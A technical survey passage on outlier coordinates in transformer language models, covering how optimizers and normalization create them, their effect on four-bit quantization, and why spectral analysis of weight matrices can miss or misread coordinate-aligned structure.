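The softmax can encourage a large vector on the first token, but it cannot favor a particular residual axis, because it acts on attention scores that do not change when the stream rotates. Something else in the training must still have favored the stored axes, possibly the form of OrthoAdam's rotation. Freely mixing all the entries of a 768 × 3,072 weight matrix would require an orthogonal matrix with 5.6 trillion entries, so in practice the optimizer must use a more restricted rotation, which could preserve some preference for the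 stored axes.

### Why normalization matters even without gains

He and colleagues' models still developed outliers without the trainable gains, but removing the standard normalization greatly reduced them, even with AdamW. Their replacement block shrinks each update before adding it to the stream and normalizes only the queries and keys. At 7 billion parameters, average kurtosis was above 600 with standard normalization, while the new block's peak stayed below 10. The two models reached about the same loss.

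A normalization without gains treats all axes alike, so it cannot choose one. It can, however, affect how similar the tokens' vectors become. He and colleagues derive an identity that connects this similarity to outliers. Let *X* hold the activations of *n* tokens in *d* coordinates, scaled so that the mean squared entry is 1, and let κ be their kurtosis measure. Then

$$n^2 d\,\kappa + \sum_{i\neq j}\left(X^\top X\right)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}\left(XX^\top\right)_{\alpha\beta}^2$$

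The right-hand side contains only inner products between tokens' vectors, so no rotation can change it. It is large when the vectors are similar. The left-hand side splits the same total into the kurtosis and the correlations between different coordinates, and a rotation can shift the total between these two terms.

Suppose all *n* tokens have the same vector, so that the right-hand side is *n*²*d*². If the vector is (√*d*, 0, …, 0), then κ = *d* and the correlations are zero. If every entry is 1 or −1, then κ = 1 and the correlations make up the rest of the right-hand side. The two cases differ only by a rotation. Similar vectors make outlier coordinates possible, but something that depends on the axes has to concentrate the similarity in those coordinates.

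The measurements fit this explanation. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer whose kurtosis peaked above 1,000 also had the most similar tokens, with an average cosine similarity that peaked above 0.8. The link between similarity and kurtosis depended on whether the optimizer scaled each weight separately. He et al. therefore attribute extreme outliers to the combination of standard normalization and Adam-like optimizers.

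### Newer models and fine-tuning

Muon has become common in large training runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it, and notes that embeddings, output matrices and scalar parameters are usually still trained with AdamW. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) adds the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. When the model has per-coordinate gains, this setup resembles Park and colleagues' second run, which had an excess kurtosis of 1,575. The switch to Muon is therefore no reason to assume that newer models lack outlier coordinates.

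Using Muon only for fine-tuning should have even less effect. An optimizer without preferred axes does not create alignment, but it does not particularly tend to remove existing alignment either. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared models fine-tuned with Muon and Adam on eight benchmarks and found only small differences in activation kurtosis. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four benchmarks, slightly lower with Adam on two, and about the same on the other two.

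### The computation without special coordinates

If outlier coordinates were necessary for the computation, a model without them should perform worse or lack some of its usual mechanisms. After 100 billion tokens, Park and colleagues' outlier-free model had a perplexity of 11.2, compared with 11.4 for the Adam model, and almost the same average score on ten benchmarks. After a trillion tokens, its average score was 44.4, compared with 45.9 for Adam. Removing the outliers could explain this small deficit, but the two runs also differed in optimizer, learning rate and architecture.

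Attention sinks persisted in the outlier-free model. In the Adam model's sink heads, a few coordinates of the queries and keys had very large values, and most tokens received negative attention scores. In the outlier-free model, the values were spread over many coordinates, and the scores were more balanced between positive and negative. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so both patterns can direct attention to the first token.

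Large activations also persisted inside the MLP of the outlier-free model. Park and colleagues plotted the inputs to a late down-projection, which reached into the thousands in that model but stayed below 100 in the Adam model. These inputs are the activations of hidden neurons, and the nonlinear function fixes the neurons' axes. A neuron could therefore still produce an extreme value and write it along a direction spread over all the coordinates of the residual stream.

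These results suggest that the preferred residual axes come from training. The optimizer and the gains favor certain axes, but models can learn attention sinks and predict text about equally well without outlier coordinates. Once an analyst has folded the gains of an ordinary transformer, ignoring the residual axes loses no information about its function. But it loses some evidence of how the model was trained and hides which operations on the stored numbers would damage the model.

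### What the axes change in practice

The choice of axes can matter a lot when a model is stored in four bits, even if the function it computes does not depend on them. Four bits allow only 16 values, and a common method spaces them evenly, with the spacing set by the largest absolute value in a vector. Suppose one coordinate is 400 and the other 4,095 are random, with a typical size of 1. With levels from −7 to 7, the spacing is 400/7, or about 57, so all the other coordinates round to zero.

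Ashkboos and colleagues' QuaRot avoids this by multiplying by a randomized Hadamard matrix, an orthogonal matrix whose entries all have the same magnitude. This spreads the value of 400 across all the coordinates, adding 6.25 or −6.25 to each. The largest number is then about 10, and the spacing between rounding levels is about 1.4. The typical rounding error falls to about 0.4, which preserves much of the information in the other coordinates.

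When weights, activations, and stored keys and values were all rounded to four bits, LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of 6.10 with QuaRot, compared with 5.47 before rounding. With SmoothQuant, which rescales each coordinate using sample data but does not rotate, the perplexity was 83.12. The methods also differ in that QuaRot by default uses GPTQ, a more careful way to round weights, and applies extra rotations inside the MLP and attention blocks.

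Park and colleagues provide a more controlled comparison. They added the parts of QuaRot one at a time to their Adam-trained and outlier-free models and measured the four-bit perplexity after each addition:

| Method | Adam model | Outlier-free model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rounding | 14,475.51 | 45.92 |
| Add rotation of MLP hidden activations | 4,794.00 | 19.27 |
| Add GPTQ | 3,723.46 | 14.29 |
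| Add the remaining QuaRot rotations | 16.62 | 14.38 |

The last addition reduced the Adam model's perplexity by a factor of 224 but did not help the outlier-free model. Because it includes rotations inside the attention heads, some of the improvement may not come from the residual stream. The rotations leave the singular values of the folded weight matrices unchanged, even though rounding ruins the unrotated Adam model and leaves the rotated one usable.

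Rotation spreads a large value without removing it. *OffQ* (2026) reports that activations still vary widely after the best rotation-based methods, which makes full four-bit storage unreliable. It uses a special Hadamard rotation that gives groups of coordinates a shared offset. In the example above, every coordinate in a group would contain +6.25, and the rounding method could subtract this constant before choosing its levels. *SmoothRot* (2025) combines QuaRot with a separate scaling of each coordinate at the input of the down-projection, where the most extreme values occur. This closes about 10–30% of the remaining performance gap to the unrounded model.

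## Coordinate outliers that look like low-rank structure

A weight matrix with one column of very large norm has one very large singular value. An analyst who sees only the spectrum will correctly report a strong low-rank component, since a single column is a matrix of rank one, but can't tell that the component lies on one residual coordinate. Some of the usual conclusions from low-rank structure are wrong in this case.

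### A band as a rank-one term

Let *w*_j be column *j* of a reading matrix *W*, and let $W_{-j}$ be the same matrix with that column set to zero. Then

$$W = W_{-j} + w_j e_j^\top$$

The last term has rank one, with singular value ‖w_j‖, input direction e_j and output direction w_j/‖w_j‖. In a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the band is a row, and e_j is the output direction.

The band produces an outlier singular value only if it is long enough. Take a large *d* × *d* matrix of independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation *s*, and multiply one column by *k*. A standard result for random matrices gives a separate singular value only when *k* exceeds √2:

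$$\sigma_1 \approx s\sqrt{d}\,\frac{k^2}{\sqrt{k^2-1}}, \qquad (v_1)_j^2 \approx \frac{k^2-2}{k^2-1}$$

The second formula gives the share of the top input direction's squared length that falls on coordinate *j*. For *d* = 4,096 and *s* = 0.02, the edge of the bulk is at 2.56:

| Column length relative to the others | Largest singular value | Share of the input direction on coordinate *j* |
|---|---|---|
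| 1.2 | 2.56 | about 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.58 | 20% |
| 2 | 2.96 | 67% |
| 3 | 4.07 | 88% |
| 5 | 6.53 | 96% |

The spectrum does not show whether such a direction is spread over many coordinates, although people often picture low-rank structure that way.

A large singular value also does not show that the direction is a learned semantic feature. If coordinate *j* has nearly the same value *a* on every token, the band adds about *a*·w_j to every output, so it acts as a bias and carries almost no information about the text. If the band only compensates for a small gain on coordinate *j*, it may disappear when that gain is folded into the matrix.

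The number of outlier singular values can also differ from the number of outlier coordinates. If columns *i* and *j* are $\alpha b$ and $\beta b$ for the same vector *b*, they form a single rank-one term, $b(\alpha e_i + \beta e_j)^\top$. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that the coordinates with massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B rise together in nearly fixed ratios, because almost the same input direction triggers all of them. Together, these coordinates therefore produce one large singular value in a matrix of activations.

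### Spectral outliers in 11 models

Dewage and colleagues measured spectra and coordinates in the attention matrices of 11 models: BERT-base, RoBERTa-base, OPT-125M, LLaMA-1-7B, LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-3-mini and three sizes of Qwen2.5. They counted the singular values above an estimated Marchenko–Pastur edge and computed their energy, which is their share of the sum of all squared singular values.

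In LLaMA-2-7B, the average query matrix had 1,519 outlier singular values with 87.8% of the energy, and the average value matrix had 1,392 with 79.0%. Dewage and colleagues conclude that query matrices contain the most learned structure. They also report an effect of grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. In LLaMA-3-8B, which uses it, the average value matrix had 219 outlier singular values, compared with 1,535 for the query matrix.

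Their low estimate of the noise variance makes the threshold too low to support these conclusions. For a square matrix of pure noise, the singular values divided by *s*√*d* follow a quarter-circle:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{4-y^2}, \qquad 0 \le y \le 2$$

With *y* = 2 sin φ, the share of singular values below *y* is (2φ + sin 2φ)/π. This equals one half at *y*² ≈ 0.653, so the true edge, *y*² = 4, is about 6.1 times the median squared singular value. Putting their variance estimate into the standard formula gives an edge at only twice the median, or *y*² ≈ 1.306. In pure noise, 31.4% of the singular values (about 1,288 of 4,096) lie above this estimated edge. The share of the energy below *y* is (4φ − sin 4φ)/2π, which is 28% at the estimated edge, so the other 72% is counted as signal.

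The full Marchenko–Pastur law gives the same comparison for matrices that are not square:

| Matrix | Singular values | Above the threshold in pure noise | Above the threshold as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, query | 4,096 | 31% (72% of energy) | 37% (88%) |
| LLaMA-2-7B, value | 4,096 | 31% (72%) | 34% (79%) |
| LLaMA-3-8B, value | 1,024 | 13% (25%) | 21% (43%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, value | 256 | 10% (18%) | 11% (18%) |
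| Qwen2.5-0.5B, value | 128 | 9% (15%) | 10% (16%) |

The close match in the last two rows is good evidence that Dewage and colleagues combined the standard formula with their low estimate of the variance. It also means that noise is enough to explain the supposed outliers in those two sets of value matrices.

The shape of the matrices largely explains the effect of grouped-query attention on the outlier counts. A value matrix in LLaMA-3-8B has a quarter as many singular values as a query matrix, and a smaller share of them passes the threshold by chance. Noise alone would put 9.3 times as many singular values above the threshold in the query matrix as in the value matrix, and the reported ratio is 7.0. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, noise would give a ratio of about 25, and the reported ratio is 27. It is fairer to compare the value matrix with the key matrix, which has the same shape. In LLaMA-3-8B,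 the key matrix had 341 values above the threshold and the value matrix had 219, so the value matrix does look closer to noise.

The excess over noise in LLaMA-2-7B shows that training has changed the spectra, but it does not show how many singular values lie above the true noise edge. Staats and colleagues found only a few outliers in a query matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, using an edge estimated from the variance of all the matrix's entries. That variance includes the learned part, which raises the estimated edge, so the true number of outliers probably lies between the two results.

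### Entry counts that repeat the spectral counts

Dewage and colleagues also report how many individual weights lie more than four standard deviations from zero, but their table of totals appears to list outlier singular values instead. For the query matrices of LLaMA-2-7B, the table gives 48,599 outlier entries. These matrices average 1,518.7 outlier singular values each, which comes to 48,598 over 32 layers. The totals for the value matrices match in the same way. Across all four types of matrix, the table gives 186,277 outlier entries for this model, while the count of outlier singular values in the ablation experiments is 186,273.

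The ablation experiments give very different numbers for the entries themselves:

| LLaMA-3-8B | Entries in the table of totals | Entries zeroed in the ablation | Share of all entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 49,133 | 883,337 | 0.16% |
| Key | 10,921 | 234,239 | 0.17% |
| Value | 7,012 | 98,866 | 0.07% |

Dewage and colleagues argue from the totals that query and output matrices hold 85–93% of the outlier entries under grouped-query attention. If the totals are spectral counts, these percentages describe the singular values, and much of the effect again comes from the shapes of the matrices. Judging by the ablation counts, large entries are about equally common in query and key matrices and less than half as common in value matrices.

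A Gaussian matrix would have only 0.006% of its weights beyond four standard deviations, so all three types have many more large weights than chance would produce. Bands could be the reason. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a column with three times the usual standard deviation would contain about 750 of these large weights, so about 37 such columns would account for all of them in an average query matrix of LLaMA-3-8B.

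Unusually large rows would have the same effect, and the heatmaps of Dewage and colleagues show horizontal bands in the query matrices. These rows belong to attention heads rather than residual coordinates. The heatmaps also show vertical bands in the output matrices, which the paper describes as preferred output dimensions. But given the matrix shape in the paper, the columns of an output matrix also belong to heads, and its rows correspond to the residual coordinates.

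### Bands that persist across layers

The paper's evidence about residual coordinates comes from a separate measurement that does not depend on the threshold or the table of totals. Dewage and colleagues computed the norm of every column of the query, key and value matrices and of every row of the output matrices. They called a column or row a band if its norm was more than four standard deviations above the average, and called a band persistent if it appeared at the same coordinate in at least three layers.

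LLaMA-2-7B had 54 persistent coordinates in at least one type of matrix, LLaMA-3-8B had 164, and BERT-base had 11. Some of them appeared in almost every layer:

| Model (layers) | Coordinate | Query | Key | Value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B (32) | 2533 | 32 | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| LLaMA-2-7B (32) | 3431 | 25 | 28 | 0 | 8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B (32) | 1512 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| LLaMA-3-8B (32) | 4055 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
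| BERT-base (12) | 381 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| BERT-base (12) | 308 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The two most persistent coordinates of LLaMA-2-7B seem to have different roles. Coordinate 2533, which also carries massive activations, appears as a band mainly in the matrices that read from the stream. Coordinate 1512 appears as a band in every output matrix but in very few query or key matrices, so attention writes to it much more strongly than it reads from it.

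Dewage and colleagues do not mention folding, which could change the result for coordinate 2533 if its gain is small. Gains can differ strongly at a few fixed coordinates. *BERT Busters* (2021) identified outlier dimensions in BERT models as those whose LayerNorm gain and offset were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. Folding a gain does not change an output matrix, so the bands at coordinate 1512 would remain.

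It is also unclear how many of these bands produce outlier singular values. In a Gaussian matrix of this size, column norms vary by only about 1.1%, so a column 4.4% longer than average would count as a band, but it would have to be 41% longer to produce a singular value above the bulk. Column norms vary more in trained matrices, but we cannot tell from the layer counts alone whether a band is strong enough to produce an outlier.

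### What removing parts of the matrices shows

Dewage and colleagues set all 112,458 outlier singular values in Mistral-7B's attention matrices to zero. Accuracy fell from 81.4% to 25.6% on HellaSwag, which asks for the right continuation of a text, and from 62.7% to 26.9% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. Guessing would give 25% on both. In LLaMA-2-7B, they instead removed randomly chosen singular values below the outlier threshold, as many as that model had above it. HellaSwag accuracy fell by 5.0 percentage points and MMLU accuracy by 12.9.

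This comparison matches the number of singular values removed but not their size. The values removed from Mistral-7B held 44–88% of the energy, depending on the type of matrix, while those removed from LLaMA-2-7B held only about 7–11%, judging by the reported averages. The two results also come from different models. They show that a model cannot work without the larger part of its attention matrices. Any nearby threshold would probably give the same result, so they do not confirm that this one separates learned structure from noise.

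Some singular values below the threshold do matter. In the experiments on LLaMA-3-8B, removing about 27% of the below-threshold singular values from the value matrices reduced MMLU accuracy from 66.0% to 25.4%.

Only the removal of individual entries depends on the coordinate axes. In LLaMA-3-8B, setting the outlier entries of the key matrices to zero lowered MMLU accuracy by 21.8 points, compared with 17.2 for the query matrices and 4.8 for the value matrices. That is a large effect for less than 0.2% of the entries, although the paper lists no comparison with zeroing the same number of ordinary entries. Keys may be more sensitive because damage to one key head in this model affects the four query heads that share it.

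None of these experiments removes the bands, so they cannot show how much of the damage from deleting outlier singular values comes from a few coordinates.

### Top directions that resist interpretation

An outlier coordinate could explain why the top direction was usually the least informative in Millidge and Black's word lists for GPT-2. If the top direction of a matrix lies almost entirely on coordinate *c*, its word list ranks the vocabulary by the output matrix's weights for *c*. Every matrix with a strong band at *c* would then give nearly the same list, even if the matrices differed in other ways.

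The closest direct test is in Macocco, Graichen and colleagues' *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025). They ran eight models on 50,000 passages and looked for coordinates whose last-layer values were extreme on at least half of the passages. Pythia-12B had 36 such coordinates out of 5,120. They then decomposed that model's last MLP output matrix and marked the entries of each output direction that were more than three standard deviations from the mean. Outlier coordinates accounted for 4 of the 7 marked entries in the first direction and 25 of the 43 in the second, compared with about 0.05 and 0.3 expected by chance.

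The matrix's strongest directions thus write much more to the outlier coordinates than to most others, but those coordinates may make up only a small part of a direction's squared length. An entry of exactly three standard deviations accounts for 0.18% of the squared length, so 25 of them could make up as little as 4.4%.

Setting all 36 outlier coordinates to zero reduced Pythia-12B's accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3% and made its predictions more varied. When Macocco and colleagues kept only those 36, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. The outlier coordinates raise the scores of common words regardless of context, and the other coordinates have to outweigh them when a rarer word fits better. Five of the eight models behaved this way. Removing the outlier coordinates had little effect in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, and Stable-12B showed no clear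 preference for common words.

This mechanism fits the ordering by word frequency in Millidge and Black's top directions. The connection is an inference, since Macocco and colleagues did not study GPT-2 and examined only matrices at the end of the network. If the inference is right, the top direction adjusts for word frequency, and a search for a shared topic among its words would miss that function.

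Outlier coordinates cannot be the only explanation, because Brown saw the same pattern in VGG-16, which has no residual stream.

### Overlap with the activations

A single coordinate could also produce the overlap that Staats and colleagues found between singular vectors and activations. If coordinate *c* varies much more than the others, the activations' main direction of variation is close to e_c. If the weight matrix also has a strong band at *c*, its top input direction is close to e_c, so the two directions overlap almost completely.

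The same can happen at the lower end of the spectrum. In a random 3,072 × 768 matrix, a column half as long as the others produces a singular value of about 0.41s√3072, below the lower edge at 0.5s√3072. About 83% of the squared length of that singular value's input direction lies on the short column's coordinate. Training might shorten a column in this way when its coordinate varies a lot, which would limit that coordinate's influence.

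Several things limit this explanation. Staats and colleagues subtracted the average activation first, so a coordinate that is large but constant has no effect on their result. Normalization also limits massive activations to √*d* before the gain is applied. A coordinate that reaches this limit on one token out of *T* gains about *d*/*T* in variance, which is 4 for *d* = 4,096 and *T* = 1,024. Typical coordinates have a variance of about 1, so this one stands out only moderately. And because singular vectors are perpendicular to each other, a few coordinates can account for only a few of them.

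Outlier coordinates could plausibly cause some of the overlap, but this remains an inference. The timing does not rule this out. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that massive activations emerge in Pythia-410M after about 1,000 updates, and the overlap was also present by then.

### Effective rank of the activations

The evidence is much stronger for a related effect, in which a matrix with one row of activations per token has a very low effective rank in the middle layers of many models. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a single token whose activation vector has a very large norm is enough to cause this.

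Let *x*₀ be the first token's vector, *M* its squared length and *R* the sum of the squared lengths of all the other tokens' vectors. The largest squared singular value of the activation matrix *X* is the maximum of ‖*Xv*‖² over all vectors *v* of length 1. Choosing *v* = *x*₀/‖*x*₀‖ gives a lower bound:

$$\sigma_1^2 \;\ge\; M + \sum_{i\neq 0}\frac{(x_i\cdot x_0)^2}{\|x_0\|^2} \;=\; M + \alpha R$$

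Here α is the average squared cosine between *x*₀ and the other vectors, weighted by their squared lengths. Dividing by the total energy, *M* + *R*, shows that the first singular value accounts for at least (*c* + α)/(*c* + 1) of it, where *c* = *M*/*R*.

Suppose a text has 1,024 tokens and the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of the others. Then *c* is 10,000/1,023, or about 9.8, and the first singular value holds at least about 91% of the energy even if α is zero. Using more texts would not lower this share much, because the long vectors point the same way. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the first token's vector in Qwen3-4B keeps nearly the same direction across different inputs and across the layers after the massive activation appears.

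How low the effective rank falls depends on its definition. If the other 1,023 vectors in this example are random and have 4,096 coordinates, (Σσ_i²)²/Σσ_i⁴ is about 1.2. Many papers use the exponential of the entropy of the shares σ_i²/Σσ_k², which is about 2.6. Li and colleagues, who link the low effective rank to an outlier coordinate on the first token, use the unsquared shares σ_i/Σσ_k. Their formula gives about 700 for the same matrix, so effective ranks from different papers are often not comparable.

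Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the causal claim by removing the first MLP's contribution to the first token in LLaMA-3-8B. The entropy of the squared singular values then stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits in later layers instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. The activations were still far from evenly spread across directions, so the first token is not the only cause of their low effective rank.

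The proof uses only the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them, so a low effective rank does not show that any coordinate is special.

A few tokens with extreme norms seem to cause much of the apparent low-rank structure in the residual stream. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) collected 10 million activation vectors from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and excluded those with extreme norms. The effective rank was then about 90% of the full dimension for the residual stream, but only about 60% for attention outputs, so the lower rank of attention outputs must have some other cause.

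*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two directions explained 50–90% of the middle-layer variance in models with very large activations there, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, with values around 8,000. Models without such activations needed hundreds of directions. This second group included LLaMA-3-8B, whose largest value was only 30–40, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a massive activation on its first token. The two papers probably measured different tokens, which would also explain why they disagree about the effective rank.

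*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta et al., 2026) checked whether outlier coordinates affect comparisons between models. In the last layer of eight models, the five coordinates with the highest variance held 19% of the total variance on average. Clipping these coordinates at three standard deviations did not change the order of the models by effective rank.

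Limiting a coordinate to three standard deviations is a mild test because, if the coordinate varies like a Gaussian, this removes less than 1% of its variance, however large that variance is. The last layer is also a poor place to look for massive activations, since models usually cancel them before the end. In all eight models, Chakraborty and colleagues found the lowest effective ranks in the middle layers, where massive activations are usually present.

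## Coordinate structure that leaves no trace in the spectrum

A weight can be far larger than any other in its matrix and still not produce an outlier singular value. In a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the singular values reach 128 times the standard deviation of the entries, so a weight of 30 standard deviations does not produce one that stands out. Structure that involves every coordinate can also leave no trace in the spectrum, as in a matrix that only reorders the coordinates.

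### The detection threshold

Let *N* be an *m* × *n* matrix of independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation *s*, and add a rank-one term θuvᵀ, where *u* and *v* have length 1. The sum has an outlier singular value only if

$$\theta > s\,(mn)^{1/4}$$

Above this threshold, the outlier lies at

$$\sigma_1 \approx \frac{\sqrt{(\theta^2+s^2m)(\theta^2+s^2n)}}{\theta}$$

*Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* (Perry, Wein and colleagues, 2018) traces results of this kind to work by Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005) on sample covariance matrices and later work by Péché and Féral on symmetric matrices. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) proves a general version for rectangular matrices.

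The square case shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose *W* = *N* + θuvᵀ has a singular value *z* above the whole bulk, with singular vectors *y* and *x*, so that *Wx* = *zy* and *W*ᵀ*y* = *zx*. Writing out *W* gives

$$zy - Nx = \theta\,(v\cdot x)\,u, \qquad zx - N^\top y = \theta\,(u\cdot y)\,v$$

Solving for *x* and *y* and taking dot products with *v* and *u* leaves sums over the singular values ν_i of the noise, weighted by how much *u* and *v* overlap with its singular vectors. Those vectors point in random directions, so the weights average out and the condition becomes

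$$\frac{1}{\theta} = g(z), \qquad g(z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i \frac{z}{z^2-\nu_i^2}$$

The function *g* falls as *z* grows, so it is largest at the edge of the bulk, where it equals 1/(*s*√*d*). If θ is smaller than *s*√*d*, then 1/θ is larger than any value *g* takes above the bulk, and no outlier exists. This condition does not depend on the directions *u* and *v*, so a single large entry and a faint pattern spread over the whole matrix have the same threshold.

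The formula also explains why a column must be 41% longer than the others to separate. Noise already gives the column a length of about *s*√*d*. The smallest independent vector that makes it separate also has length *s*√*d*, and adding that vector makes the column about √2 times as long.

### How large a hidden weight can be

In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix whose entries have standard deviation *s*, a single large entry must exceed 64*s* to produce an outlying singular value. An entry of 30*s* is below this threshold but obvious in the weights. If the 16.8 million entries were Gaussian, the largest would be about 5.5*s*, and the chance of any entry reaching 30*s* would be about 1 in 10¹⁹⁰. An entry of 30*s* also makes its column about 10% longer, nine times the typical chance variation of 1.1%.

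The singular values change slightly. The entry raises the sum of their squares by 900*s*², but in a random matrix of this size that sum varies by about 5,800*s*² by chance, so even an analyst who knew *s* exactly could not tell whether the entry was there.

The gap between what is visible in the entries and what is visible in the spectrum widens as models grow:

| Width *d* | Largest Gaussian entry | Single entry that separates | Chance variation in column length |
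|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 4.9*s* | 28*s* | 2.6% |
| 4,096 | 5.5*s* | 64*s* | 1.1% |
| 16,384 | 6.0*s* | 128*s* | 0.6% |

Large entries combine into a stronger rank-one term only if they share rows or columns. Four entries of 30*s* in the same column form a term of strength 60*s*, which stays hidden in the bulk of the singular values, while five form a term of strength 67*s*, which separates from the bulk. A hundred such entries, no two in the same row or column, form a hundred terms of strength 30*s*, and all of them stay hidden.

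### A published super weight

The down-projection of OLMo-1B has shape 2,048 × 8,192, which again gives a threshold of 64*s*. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* reports a mean magnitude of 0.206 for the super weights it tracked in this model and 0.83 for the model's largest weights. Whether these weights exceed the threshold depends on *s*, which one can estimate in two ways.

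The first estimate of *s* comes from the neighboring weights. If a super weight is 58 times as large as its neighbors, their average magnitude is about 0.0035, which for Gaussian weights means *s* ≈ 0.0044 and a threshold of 0.28. The second estimate comes from the length of row 1764, which *Superweight Surgery* reports as about 1.14. Spread over 8,192 entries, that length gives *s* ≈ 0.0126 and a threshold of 0.81. Under either estimate, a weight of 0.206 is too small to produce an outlier singular value on its own, while a weight of 0.83 would produce one, though it barely exceeds the second threshold.

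The two super weights in row 1764 of the second layer form a single rank-one term because they share a row. Assuming the rest of the row is typical of the matrix, the pair produces a singular value separate from the rest of the spectrum only if it accounts for more than a third of the row's squared length, which would require a combined length of at least 0.66.

The repair described in *Superweight Surgery* should be much easier to see in the spectrum than the weight it replaced. The learned patch is a vector of length 3.01 added to the row that contained that weight. With *s* = 0.0126, it should produce a singular value of about 3.3, well above the edge of the bulk at 1.7. The patch's effect is spread over tens of entries, but the singular value depends on their combined length.

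### What a test based on eigenvalues can detect

An analyst might hope that a cleverer statistic, using all the singular values and not just the largest, could find a term below the threshold. Perry and colleagues proved that this cannot work reliably in a closely related setting. They studied symmetric *n* × *n* matrices

$$Y = \lambda\,xx^\top + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,G$$

where *G* is symmetric Gaussian noise and the spike *x* is a vector of length 1. The largest eigenvalue separates when λ > 1. If λ < 1, no test that uses only the eigenvalues can tell such matrices from pure noise with error rates that go to zero as *n* grows, whatever the direction of the spike.

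The proof relies on symmetry. Rotating *Y* changes neither its eigenvalues nor the distribution of the noise, so a spike along a coordinate axis produces the same distribution of eigenvalues as a spike in a random direction. When λ < 1, no test can reliably detect a spike in a random direction, even if it uses every entry of *Y*. An eigenvalue test therefore cannot reliably detect the axis-aligned spike either, because it would detect the random one equally well.

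Perry, Wein and colleagues (2016) explain in *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA for Spiked Random Matrices and Synchronization* that, for a related model, testing only the eigenvalues loses nothing if the spike is equally likely to point in any direction. The eigenvalues are inadequate only when some directions are more likely than others, as with a privileged basis.

A test can still do slightly better than guessing. Perry and colleagues show that a test with false-alarm rate α and detection rate *p* must satisfy

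$$\frac{p^2}{\alpha} + \frac{(1-p)^2}{1-\alpha} \le M$$

where *M* is the average squared likelihood ratio under pure noise. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a matrix is with and without the spike.

The same argument works for weight matrices, which are not symmetric, with separate rotations on the left and right. For a large square matrix with a randomly directed rank-one term, *M* ≈ 1/√(1 − *t*⁴), where *t* = θ/(*s*√*d*). For an entry of 30*s* in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, *t* = 0.47 and *M* is about 1.025. A test of the singular values with a 5% false-alarm rate could find this entry at most about 8.4% of the time, while checking the largest entry would find it practically every time.

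A test that uses the coordinates may do better, depending on how many of them the spike occupies. A spike on one coordinate of *Y* adds λ to a single diagonal entry. The largest diagonal entry of the noise is about 2√(ln *n*/*n*), or 0.09 for *n* = 4,096, so this spike stands out even when λ is well below 1.

Patterns that cover a few percent of the coordinates are much harder to find. If roughly 5.4% of a spike's entries are nonzero, an exhaustive search can detect it for some values of λ below 1. With *n* = 4,096, the search covers more than 10³⁷⁰ sets of 221 coordinates. Perry and colleagues cite a conjecture that no efficient algorithm can detect such a spike below λ = 1 when the nonzero fraction stays fixed as *n* grows. If at least 18.4% of the entries are nonzero, they prove that no test works reliably below λ = 1. Looking at the coordinates therefore helps most when the structure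 is concentrated on very few of them.

These theorems describe idealized noise matrices in the limit of large size. They show what the spectrum can miss under favorable conditions but do not give exact thresholds for a trained model.

### Structure with a flat spectrum

Some coordinate structure produces no outlier singular values, however large the matrix's entries are. A permutation matrix reorders the coordinates, and a diagonal matrix of 1s and −1s flips the signs of some of them. Both are orthogonal, so all their singular values are 1, like those of the identity and of a random rotation. Multiplying such a matrix by a positive number *c* changes every singular value to *c*.

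Adding noise hides this kind of structure even better. Adding 10*s* to every diagonal entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of Gaussian noise with standard deviation *s* makes the matrix weakly copy each coordinate. The average diagonal entry is then 640 standard errors from zero, and the kurtosis of all the entries rises from 3 to about 5.3. But the spectrum looks like that of slightly stronger noise. The sum of squared singular values rises by 2.4%, which an analyst who estimates *s* from the matrix would attribute to the noise. According to the standard formula for this case, the edge of the bulk is only about 0.03% away from where it would be in pure noise with the same sum of squares, which is less than its normal chance variation.

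Permuting the columns of this matrix moves the large entries off the diagonal but leaves the singular values unchanged. In an MLP input matrix, a set of neurons would then each have their largest weight on a different residual coordinate. No coordinate's column would have an unusually large norm, so searching for bands would not reveal the pattern either.

Suppose an attention head's value-output product copies 128 coordinates of the residual stream unchanged and discards the others. The product has 128 singular values of 1, and the rest are zero. A head that flips the signs of these coordinates has the same spectrum, and so does one that copies a random 128-dimensional subspace.

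The trace of the product, the sum of its diagonal entries, distinguishes some of these cases. It is 128 for the copying head and −128 for the head that flips every sign. But the trace does not change when the residual stream rotates, so it is 128 whether a head copies 128 coordinates or a random 128-dimensional subspace.

### Rows that look ordinary until the model runs

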